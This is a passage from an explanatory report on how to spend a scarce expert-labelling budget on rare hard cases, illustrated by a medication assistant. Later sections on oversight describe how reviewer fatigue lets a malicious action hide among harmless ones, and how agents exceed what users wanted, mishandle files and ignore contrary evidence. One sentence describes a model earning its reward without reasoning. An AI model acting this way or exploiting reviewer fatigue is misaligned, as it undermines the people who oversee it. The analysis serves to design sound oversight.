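These figures assume that hard questions also become quicker to judge, which is doubtful. If each hard question still takes 20 minutes and only ordinary ones take four, the pharmacist can get through about 6,400 flagged questions, of which about 890 are hard, more than three times as many as before. Most of the saving comes from false alarms, which make up 86% of the flagged questions. A developer could use the quick method to clear false alarms and keep full expert judgement for the rest, provided that the quick method doesn't misclassify hard questions as ordinary. The pharmacist can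 test that by fully reviewing a random sample of the cleared questions.

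## Choosing which labelled cases to train on

The training rule for dividing the budget assumes that the assistant learns nothing about hard questions from labels on ordinary ones. If it does learn something, the developer can train mostly on easy questions, which the pharmacist labels quickly and reliably, and get few labels on hard ones. Researchers call this transfer *easy-to-hard generalisation* and disagree about how far it extends. Some find that the hardest cases are the best to train on.

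### The case for easy labels

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested language models on questions ranging from primary-school science to university physics. They gave a model no examples, easy examples or hard examples, and measured its accuracy on hard questions only. The share of the benefit that easy examples recover is

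(easy − none) / (hard − none).

If a model gets 50% of hard questions right with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the improvement that hard examples bring. For Llama 2 70B, with eight or ten examples in its prompt, this share was between 70% and 100%. It fell as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the questions widened. On university science questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the improvement and third-grade examples 57%.

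Easy labels can be a better use of a labelling budget even if each hard label improves the model more. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, and found that spending the budget on easy labels usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions. Easy labels also did better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

Hase and colleagues think that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining. Easy labels may therefore be enough for lithium and dehydration, which pharmacology textbooks cover, but they can't supply a fact the model never learned.

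A reward model trained on easy problems may transfer to hard ones better than a policy does, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model only on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, instead of relying on weak supervisors to label the harder problems. They then used the reward model to train a policy on all five levels. The policy solved 34.0% of 500 test problems, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier system, which was trained on labels from every level. But most of the policy's improvement over its starting point was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On levels 4 and 5 it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems.

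Later results are mixed. Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on either levels 1 to 3 or the whole of MATH. The model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 14.9% of level 5, the hardest problems, after training on levels 1 to 3, but only 12.5% after training on all levels. A control run that used problems from all levels, but only as many as in the levels 1 to 3 set, did even worse, so the size of the training set doesn't explain the result. At 3 billion parameters, the two training sets gave almost the same overall accuracy. The team expects the pattern to reverse in models above 70 billion parameters.

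Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They ranked questions in six benchmarks by how thousands of models had answered them, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each question a difficulty β and each model an ability θ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

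One study divided each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty and fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time. Accuracy improved most on groups close in difficulty to the training group. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models ended up less accurate than before training. This happened whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions.

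Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated transfer because they mostly used human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, which hardly correlate with what is difficult for models. A "hard" test set would then contain many questions that are easy for a model. But some of the losses in their own experiments may come from overfitting, because each model made five passes over a small training group. Three of the six benchmarks have about 1,300 questions each, which leaves about 130 per group.

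### The case for hard labels

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) asked which tenth of a pool is best to train on when a developer can use only that much. Their main pool was the 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K's training set. They had each model attempt every problem five times and ranked the problems by the share of correct attempts. They then trained on the easiest, middle or hardest tenth, or on a random tenth. The table gives the gain in test accuracy, in percentage points.

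| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

Training on the hardest tenth worked best for every model, but it beat training on a random tenth by only 1 to 5 points. On a second task, tracking objects as they change places, the advantage was 4 to 15 points, though a tenth of that pool was only about 12 problems. Pikus and colleagues also report that only training on hard problems helped Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, a much harder mathematics competition. This is very weak evidence, because the test had 15 questions and the model solved six instead of five.

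The method reduces training time but not the number of labels needed. The researchers measured difficulty by comparing each attempt with the correct answer, so they needed the answers to all 7,473 problems before they could choose 747. The paper nevertheless describes the pool as unlabelled and presents the method as a way to make a limited annotation budget go further. To copy the method exactly, the pharmacist would have to supply the right answer to every question in the medication pool.

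The developer could roughly estimate a question's difficulty without labels by checking how much the assistant's repeated answers disagree, though this misses questions where the assistant keeps giving the same wrong answer. If nothing identifies hard questions in advance, the developer has to use a random sample, which was nearly as good on GSM8K.

### Cases the model always fails or always solves

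Pikus and colleagues trained their models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares a model's attempts at the same problem. The model writes a group of attempts, here eight, and a program gives each a reward r of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Each attempt then gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.

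Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, and each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't learn to favour any attempt over another. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, but the advantages are still zero in both cases.

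A model that solves a problem with probability p produces a mixed group with probability

1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8.

This is 99% when p is 50%, 57% when p is 10% or 90%, and about 8% when p is 1% or 99%. Problems are therefore most useful for GRPO when the model solves them some of the time.

This also explains much of the difference between the easiest and hardest tenths. When Qwen3-4B trained on the hardest GSM8K problems, about 340 of the 1,000 training steps had mixed results and so were useful, compared with about 37 on the easiest. Training on the easy problems worked badly largely because the model had already mastered them, so the difference doesn't show that hard problems teach something easy ones can't.

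The same selection rule could fail completely in a more difficult pool. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model failed all 64 attempts on 595 of 5,586 MATH problems (10.7%). The hardest tenth of that pool would therefore consist entirely of problems that give GRPO almost no signal.

"Hard" therefore means different things in the two debates. A model with 14 billion parameters can solve the hardest grade-school problems, while one with 1.5 billion cannot solve most level 5 competition problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) supports this reading (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify). Its models gained most from problems of medium difficulty, and training on easy and medium problems together beat training on the full set. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with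 Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on medium programming problems did best on both medium and hard tests. However, a mix of successes and failures on a problem does not ensure that a model will learn it. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) finds that models fail to learn about half of the problems on which they earn some reward.

A few worked answers can teach a model to solve hard problems that it fails without guidance. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) tests this with artificial problems, where each hard problem requires four difficult decisions that never occur in easy ones. Ordinary GRPO reached 99.1% accuracy on easy problems and 0% on hard ones. The team gave the model an imperfect worked reference during practice and kept a guided answer only if it was correct and improved on the unguided attempts. An average of 7.4 such answers per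 run was enough to raise accuracy on hard problems to 99.5%. This is the clearest evidence that hard cases can teach something easy ones cannot. So few answers were enough because all the hard problems drew on the same eight types of decision.

GRPO is also harder to use for the medication assistant because each pharmacist verdict grades only one answer, whereas a single correct number can be used to grade every attempt at an arithmetic problem. If the pharmacist marked every attempt, 2,000 labels would cover only 250 groups of eight attempts. The developer would do better to have the pharmacist write the correct answer or a short rubric once for each question and let an AI model grade the attempts, although that model may be least reliable on hard questions.

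### Shared methods and isolated facts

Almost all of this evidence concerns difficulty, and most of it comes from mathematics and programming, so it may not apply to rare cases. A difficult arithmetic problem may use the same operations as an easy one in more steps, but a rare drug interaction may be impossible to infer from anything else the assistant has learned. Similarly, an assistant can't learn that methotrexate is taken weekly from ten thousand correct labels on headache tablets.

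In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), most methods of training models on small graph problems also improved their performance on larger problems in the same format. Applying the same procedure to problems in another format was harder. A case can therefore be easy in principle and still require something the model did not learn in training.

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* explains when a learner has to learn rare cases one by one. In his model, the data come from many subpopulations, and knowing the label for one doesn't help predict the labels for the others. A learner *memorises* a label if it predicts that label after training on the case but probably wouldn't have done so otherwise. Feldman proves that each subpopulation the learner has seen exactly once and still gets wrong increases the learner's error, on average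 by the share of all cases that such a subpopulation can be expected to have.

In the example with 100 equal kinds of hard question, each with 100 questions in the pool, about 16 kinds turn up exactly once among 2,000 random labels. If the kinds are unrelated, an assistant that memorises those 16 labels correctly can answer about 1,600 hard questions that it would otherwise guess. An assistant that treats single odd cases as noise loses that benefit. Memorising is less useful if the kinds follow a common rule, if the model has already learned the facts, or if the kinds that turn up once are too rare and harmless to matter.

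The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments on images and text support Feldman's theory. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that a model may be able to combine rare facts it has memorised. For example, an assistant that has learned separately that trimethoprim raises potassium and that spironolactone does too might recognise the danger of taking them together. Learning isolated facts would then help the model answer more kinds of questions than were labelled.

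A learner that memorises rare labels will also memorise mistakes. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that during training a mislabelled case is statistically indistinguishable from a useful example of a rare subpopulation. Suppose the pharmacist mislabels 1% of ordinary questions. A random sample of 2,000 then contains about 20 wrong labels on ordinary questions, as many as all its labels on hard questions. Correct labels on similar questions will outweigh most of those mistakes, but if a rare case is mislabelled, there are no similar cases to correct the error.

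### Repeating or upweighting rare labels

A developer with few labelled hard cases can make each one count more in training, either by repeating it or by multiplying its contribution to the loss. On average, a weight of 100 has the same effect as 100 copies. Both methods change which errors training puts the most weight on reducing, but they add no information about kinds of question that nobody has labelled.

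Suppose the developer gives the 20 hard labels in a random sample a weight of 100 each. They then have a total weight of 2,000, slightly more than the 1,980 ordinary labels. For estimating a weighted average, the usual formula for the effective size of such a sample is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 3,980² / 201,980 ≈ 78.

The 2,000 labels therefore give an estimate about as precise as 78 equally weighted ones. If the developer instead uses the 2,000 labels on questions the 80% flagger picks out, about 278 will be hard. Giving each hard label a weight of about six then gives the hard and ordinary groups equal influence, without any single question dominating.

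Weighting a case heavily encourages overfitting. After enough repetitions, the assistant may reproduce the labelled answer about lithium and diarrhoea but still fail when someone describes the same problem in different words. It may also wrongly learn, for example, to tell everyone who mentions diarrhoea to stop their medicines. Adding different wordings and contrasting cases, checked by the pharmacist, would probably help more than repeating the same case.

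The role-of-difficulty study that favoured medium problems also includes the closest experiment to upweighting a few problems among thousands. Its team took ten problems from each level of difficulty and trained a model repeatedly on one problem at a time. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved the model's accuracy on other problems. Some hard ones helped, but many reduced it sharply, sometimes to below its starting level. In one case, the model earned its reward by stating the correct answer to a geometry problem without any reasoning. GRPO gives such lucky guesses a lot of influence, since a single success among eight attempts has an advantage of +2.65. Training on one problem alone is more extreme than upweighting a few, so the results illustrate the danger but are a poor measure of its size.

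Unlike GRPO, fine-tuning on worked answers doesn't need mixed results, but it can reduce performance on other kinds of input. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), fine-tuning a vision model on hard photographs raised its accuracy on similar photographs by 7.08% but lowered it by 14.07% on ImageNet-R, which shows the same sorts of object in other styles such as drawings.

A larger weight also increases the effect of label errors. If the pharmacist is right on 86% of hard questions, about three of the 20 hard labels are wrong, and at a weight of 100 those three count as much as 300 ordinary labels. Systematic errors can greatly reduce accuracy. In the artificial test with worked references, the reference was wrong on three of the eight types of difficult decision, and a model trained directly on it never exceeded 12.8% accuracy on hard problems.

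Getting second opinions takes comparatively few labels. Asking two more pharmacists about each of the 20 hard questions takes 40, and following the majority reduces the expected number of wrong answers from about three to about one, provided the pharmacists' errors are independent. The developer should do this before raising the weights.

Weighting a question's rewards by harm has no effect in versions of GRPO that divide by the standard deviation. Multiplying every reward in a group by 100 also multiplies the average and the standard deviation by 100, so the advantages don't change. The developer has to apply the weight to the advantages instead, or train the model on the question more often.

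### A pilot with and without hard labels

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that developers who rely on generalisation to tasks they can't evaluate have to predict the result. The developer of a medication assistant can test generalisation instead, because the pharmacist can judge hard questions. Training one version with hard labels and one without would show whether the hard labels are needed.

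Suppose again that there are 100 equal kinds of hard question. With the 80% flagger, the pharmacist would discover about 40 of these kinds in the first 370 labels or so. The developer then searches the pool for four more questions of each discovered kind, and the pharmacist labels those 160 questions too. The pilot uses about a quarter of the budget, but most of its labels remain useful for training later.

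The developer trains two versions of the assistant from the same starting point. One trains only on the ordinary questions that the flagger picked by mistake. The other trains on the same questions, except that 60 are replaced with hard ones, three from each of 20 kinds, so that both versions train on the same number of labels. The developer then tests both versions on the two remaining questions from each of those 20 kinds and all 100 questions from the other 20 kinds. The pharmacist should write down the correct answers before seeing either version's answers.

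| Without hard labels | With hard labels | Likely explanation | Best use of the next labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already good | Little change | Easy labels draw out what the model knows | Mostly easy questions |
| Poor | Better on all 40 kinds | The kinds share a method | A moderate number of varied hard questions |
| Poor | Better only on the 20 trained kinds | The kinds are isolated facts | As many new kinds as possible |
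| Poor | Little change | The model can't learn from these labels in this way | Worked answers, another training method or a stronger model |

The results will be noisy. Suppose that on the 100 questions from untrained kinds, training on the hard labels corrects 25 answers and makes 5 right answers wrong, a gain of 20 percentage points. The standard error is about 5 points if the questions are independent, but about 11 if the five questions of each kind always have the same outcome. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) recommends repeating such paired runs and comparing against random sampling at every budget. The developer can also swap the two sets of kinds and train again, which needs no new labels.

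Both versions should also answer a sample of ordinary questions. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that models gradually forget easy problems during long training on hard ones. Mixing easy problems into the training doesn't always help, because in *POPE* (2026), adding 256 easy problems to 256 hard ones hindered progress on the hard ones.

A pilot that finds no improvement may have stopped too early. According to *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026), hard problems often stay unsolved for many steps under GRPO and then abruptly become solvable. The developer should therefore train for longer or fine-tune directly on the pharmacist's written answers before giving up on hard labels. If the assistant still fails on the questions it trained on, buying more labels of the same kind is unlikely to help.

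## Sending cases to an expert during deployment

A developer can keep part of the label budget for use after release. The assistant can hand over questions it shouldn't answer alone, and the pharmacist can answer them as they arrive. Each answer helps the person who asked, and the developer can keep it as an expert label. Nobody has to search the pool for rare cases in advance, but something has to recognise them when they appear, and the pharmacist has to be available and paying attention.

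### When mistakes can't be undone

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent whose worst mistakes are permanent. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some chance μ of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent's chance of getting through all T steps is the product

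μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Most theories of learning add up rewards, which hides small risks that recur. Suppose an agent takes a 0.0001 risk of catastrophe at each step. Its average score is 99.99%, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps is about 37% (0.9999^10,000).

The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps minus the agent's. Low regret therefore means only that the agent is nearly as safe as its mentor. A pharmacist who took the same 0.0001 risk on each question would also have a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 of them. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the system.

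The agent never observes μ, because in practice people see whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. It can learn only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that the mentor's action for a similar input is almost as safe as the mentor's action for this one. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any other input x′

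|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the change in safety from reusing the answer to x′, and the right side is the distance between the two inputs times a constant L.

This assumption is demanding for medication questions, because one detail can make a safe answer dangerous. Suppose "I have diarrhoea and take ibuprofen" and "I have diarrhoea and take lithium" are 0.01 apart in the assistant's representation of text. If borrowing the ibuprofen answer for the lithium question would certainly cause a catastrophe, L has to be at least 100, and the guarantee on regret weakens in proportion to L. A representation that places the two questions far apart would allow a smaller L.

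### Asking less and less often

The paper's first result is negative and applies to any agent whose total number of requests grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so that it asks ever more rarely. In the worst case, the agent's regret approaches 1 as T grows, so it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor never would.

The proof spreads the inputs along a line and cuts the line into sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and learning which one doesn't help the agent predict the safe action in any other section. Suppose there are a million questions, 10,000 sections and 1,000 requests to the mentor. The agent makes no request in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them, which affects about 450,000 questions. With L = 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000. The expected number of catastrophes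 is about 11, and the chance of having none is about one in 77,000.

Local generalisation limits the damage from each mistake, because the risk can rise only a little within a narrow section. With as many sections as questions, the agent would have a fair chance of surviving even if it were always wrong. The proof therefore uses far more sections than requests, but far fewer sections than questions.

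Plaut and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both go to zero as T grows, provided the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Either the class must have a finite VC dimension and the inputs must not concentrate too heavily in any small region, or the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter requirement under which an adversary can choose the inputs.

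The algorithm queries the mentor at random with a small probability and uses the answers to favour candidate policies that agree with the mentor. It also queries the mentor whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has never recommended for a similar input. The random queries keep mistakes infrequent, and the queries about unfamiliar inputs limit the harm from each mistake. The second rule doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, so it can catch a confident error if the input is unusual enough.

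The two results differ in how much there is to learn. In the negative result, the number of unrelated sections grows with the number of questions, so the VC dimension has no limit. The positive result assumes a fixed VC dimension, so a finite number of answers eventually teaches the agent most of what it needs to know. If the hard slice consists of 100 unrelated kinds of case and no new ones appear, the assistant can eventually stop asking about them, but it will have to keep asking if new drugs with their own interactions keep arriving.

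The asking rate can take a very long time to become small. When a single number describes each input, the bound on the rate falls as T^(−1/6). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds for an agent facing a million questions allow about 100 mistakes, a total added risk of about 1%, and about 100,000 requests for help, which is 50 times the pharmacist's budget. With n numbers per input, the bound on the rate falls as T^(−1/(4n+2)), so for n = 10, halving the bound takes about four trillion times as many questions. A practical system may do much better than these upper bounds, but they guarantee little for text, which language models represent with hundreds of numbers or more.

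The product is also a better fit for some systems than others, such as an agent that runs a power grid, where the first catastrophe may leave nothing else to protect. Adding up the harm makes more sense for a medical assistant, which still has other patients to protect after harming one. Plaut and colleagues prove the same bound for the sum. With either objective, the agent's total excess risk goes to zero, whereas ordinary guarantees cover only the average per step. The imitation-learning bounds give less reason for hope about irreversible mistakes, partly because the expert there helps only during training, while here the agent can keep asking the mentor for help.

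### Setting a release threshold

A more common design scores each answer and releases those that reach a threshold. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, show how to choose the threshold with expert labels. One model writes an answer, a second model (the verifier) scores it from 0 to 1, and the first model revises it, for up to ten rounds. A release rule sets the threshold and a maximum number of rounds. The system releases the first answer that passes and sends the task to an expert if none does.

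Before deployment, experts judge some of the answers that the candidate rules would have released. For each rule, the method calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate equalled the tolerance, and approves the rule if that probability is small. With one rule, a tolerance of 5% and 90% confidence, 45 correct answers in a row are enough, because 0.95^45 is just below 0.10. Testing many rules makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck, so the method then requires stronger evidence. With three passing scores, 88 correct answers in a row are always enough to approve a rule that allows all ten rounds.

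The method then picks the approved rule that releases the most answers. If it approves none, experts handle every task. The guarantee holds at the chosen confidence level no matter how poor the verifier is, as long as deployment tasks resemble the pilot tasks and the models stay the same.

The number of labels needed depends mostly on the margin between the tolerance and the true error rate. Cho and Sun prove that halving the margin requires about four times as many labels, and that no other method can improve on this rate. They prove the lower bound with another two-point argument, which compares two worlds where the models give identical answers and scores. The error rate is just below the tolerance in one world and just above it in the other, so only expert judgements can distinguish them. In a simulation, a margin of five percentage points required 600 labels, and a margin of one point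 required 16,300.

Cho and Sun tested the method on questions about financial reports, with a 5% tolerance. As the number of labels rose from 1,000 to 5,000, the average share of questions released rose from 2.50% to 24.17%, with errors near 1.20%. The average share rose because the method chose one particular rule more often. With 1,000 labels, it chose that rule in 3 of 30 trials and released nothing in the other 27. With 5,000 labels, it chose the same rule in 29 trials. The rule released answers to 250 of the 1,000 test questions, and three of those answers were wrong, an error rate of 1.20%.

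The rule required the verifier's maximum score, which few answers reached. Most of the labels went to answers that had passed at lower scores and so provided no evidence about the rule. A developer who already suspected that only the strictest rule was safe could save many labels by testing that rule alone. The labels came from the benchmark's own answers, which the researchers corrected with AI assistance. No experts took part, so the study doesn't test whether experts judge such answers reliably.

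### What an average tolerance permits

An assistant can meet a 5% tolerance on average error while getting every question wrong in a slice that makes up 1% of the total. If the medication assistant gets every hard question wrong and 1% of ordinary ones, its overall error rate is 1.99%. The method would probably approve it after a few hundred labels, and all 10,000 dangerous answers would reach users. The verifier might not stop them, because it could make the same mistake about lithium and give the wrong answer the highest score.

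Lowering the tolerance to 0.5% would exclude this assistant, but it would also exclude one that is perfect on hard questions and wrong on 1% of ordinary ones. Setting a separate tolerance for hard questions avoids this. To approve a single rule at a 5% tolerance, the pharmacist has to judge at least 45 answers to hard questions, which takes about 4,500 random labels or about 320 labels on questions flagged by the 80% flagger. The 320 labels cover only the kinds of hard question that the flagger catches.

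Cho and Sun's results on difficult questions show how strict such a test can be. On a subset of 1,676 questions that mostly required several calculations, the method approved no rule at a 5% tolerance in any of 30 trials, even with 800 labels. The strictest rule had an error rate of only 1.48% on the calibration questions, but it released too few answers for the labels to establish its safety. With a 10% tolerance, the method approved that rule in 22 of 30 trials.

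Sending a question to an expert also helps only if the expert does better than the assistant. If the assistant is wrong on 20% of hard questions and the pharmacist on 14%, sending the pharmacist all 10,000 hard questions cuts wrong answers from 2,000 to 1,400. If the pharmacist is wrong on 25%, wrong answers rise to 2,500. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when companies can rely on AI agents, recalculates its results under different assumptions about human reviewers. When their assumed success rate drops from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases that need review rises by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of 496 policies send every case to a person.

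### Reviewers who get tired

The models above assume the expert is equally careful on every case. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, instead models a reviewer who tires. A guard scores each action that an AI agent proposes and sends the riskier ones to the reviewer. The reviewer judges the first C actions perfectly, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until reliability reaches 20%. With C = 25, the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action on the 45th review.

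Turan applied this formula to 125 actions, such as deleting files or installing software, which he had labelled by hand.

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if all go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, sending everything to the reviewer is less safe than sending about two thirds. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation with C = 25, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% stopped it every time until the number of harmless actions reached about 100.

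Turan says that he simulated the fatigue and didn't measure it in people. The result follows from the formula, which assumes that attention falls steadily and doesn't recover. Two thirds of the actions in his study also counted as dangerous, a far larger share than a hard slice of 1%.

Under the same formula, sending everything to review looks even worse when dangerous answers are rare. If the pharmacist has to approve 200 answers in a day and C is 25, the average chance of catching a dangerous answer is 38%. The 80% flagger would send only about 12 of the 200, which is within the pharmacist's capacity, so the pharmacist would catch every dangerous answer among them, or 80% of the total. But the ranking can change with the assumptions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), another simulation of approval prompts, finds that the best policy depends on how quickly the reviewer is assumed to tire,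 and that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the ones that matter are kept.

### How people approve agents' actions

Coding agents provide the most data on real reviewers, because many agents ask the user's permission before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

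More worryingly, only 13.6% of professional testers refused a clearly dangerous command in a controlled test from the same post. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with such a command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, a model that judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

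This is measured evidence that people catch less as requests accumulate, but it has weaknesses. Anthropic published it to justify replacing the requests with its own automatic check. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest, so fatigue may explain only part of the drop.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, reports that the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic warns against using the check in place of careful human review when the stakes are high.

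Smaller studies suggest why people approve so readily. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

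People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that its agent proposes but only 3% of individual requests, though this may be because plans contain more to object to. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent acted, by setting limits or working out a plan with it. Afterwards they took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct.

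A developer therefore shouldn't count every approval as an expert label. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and skipping review under pressure, so repeated approvals may reflect habit more than trust. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study at a financial technology company, describes an engineer whose AI agents read the code and drafted the review. The engineer checked their findings before deciding, but the system recorded only an approval. Such a reviewer may miss whatever the agents missed. Only two people answered the study's questions, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

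In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor chooses an action without seeing the agent's proposal, so the mentor can't simply approve it. A pharmacist could do the same by answering each question before reading the assistant's draft. This takes longer than approving a draft, which makes it more important to send only the right questions.

### Targeted and blanket review

Few studies compare targeted with untargeted review at the same human effort. *EviSearch* (2026) does so for a system that extracts data from reports of clinical trials into a table. The system flags a cell for review when two AI agents disagree about its contents. Reviewing the flagged cells, 15.6% of the table, raised accuracy from 91.70% to 95.22%. Reviewing the same number of cells at random raised it to 93.00%. Targeted review therefore removed 42% of the errors, compared with 16% for random review.

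The comparison measures effort by the number of cells, although disputed cells may take longer to check. The random-review figure is also the result expected if the reviewer corrects every error they see, so it doesn't account for fatigue. Most of the errors were in cells that the system hadn't flagged. Also reviewing the cells that both agents had left empty brought accuracy to 98.04%, but required reading 63.4% of the table.

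Anthropic's test suggests how fatigue could change the comparison. Suppose people who review everything catch 5% of the dangerous cases they see, and people who review a short list catch 17%. Reviewing the short list then catches more dangerous cases overall if the list contains more than 5/17, or about 29%, of them. Even a mediocre flagger could find that many. But if the flagger had 80% recall, people would catch only about 14% of all dangerous cases, so the developer also has to improve the reviews.

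The agent may be a poor judge of when to ask. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model made these judgements, so the percentages are uncertain. The results still suggest that a separate check should decide when to call the expert, because an agent that overlooks contrary evidence has no reason to ask.

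### Making handovers fit the budget

The 80% flagger marks 57,500 of a million medication questions. Answering them all would take the pharmacist about 19,000 hours, nearly 29 times the budget. The assistant could decline them and tell people to ask their own pharmacists, but that would shift the work to those pharmacists and turn away 49,500 people with ordinary questions.

Reusing answers could reduce the pharmacist's workload to a manageable size. Suppose, as before, that the questions fall into 10,000 groups of 100 similar ones, and that one answer is right for every question in a group. If the flagger marks whole groups, it marks 80 of the 100 hard groups and 495 ordinary ones. The assistant sends the pharmacist the first question from each flagged group and reuses the answer for the rest, so the pharmacist answers 575 questions instead of 57,500. The first person to ask in each flagged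 group has to wait, and needs an immediate warning if the question might be an emergency.

Reusing answers also means that the assistant repeats a pharmacist's mistake to everyone in a group. A pharmacist who is wrong on 14% of hard questions would give a wrong answer for about 11 of the 80 hard groups. Asking two more pharmacists about each of the 575 questions takes another 1,150 labels. If their errors are independent and at least two of the three have to agree, about four hard groups would get a wrong answer.

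The developer could instead spend the remaining 1,425 labels on randomly chosen unflagged groups, but these would include only about three of the 20 hard groups that the flagger missed. With these numbers, second opinions prevent more dangerous answers and leave 275 labels for checking unflagged groups.

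## Testing whether the rare cases are handled

After training the assistant and deciding which questions it hands over, the developer has to check whether it answers the hard ones safely. An overall score can't show this. Suppose the pharmacist labels the answers to 2,000 random questions and finds no mistakes. Only about 20 of those questions were hard, and an assistant that fails on one hard question in ten would get all 20 right 12% of the time.

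### No failures in n cases

By the same formula as for missing a slice, a policy that fails with probability p gets through n independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A developer who tests a policy on n cases and sees no failures can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, at least 95% of such tests would have shown a failure. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests policies trained by reinforcement learning, uses the same calculation.

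To show that the assistant fails on at most 1% of hard questions, the developer needs to test it on 299 of them and see no failures. If the developer can't recognise hard questions in advance, finding that many takes about 30,000 random labels, 15 times the budget. With the 80% flagger from the earlier example, it takes about 2,150 labels on flagged questions, still slightly over budget. Even then, the test covers only flagged questions, so an assistant could pass while being wrong on all 2,000 hard questions that the flagger misses.

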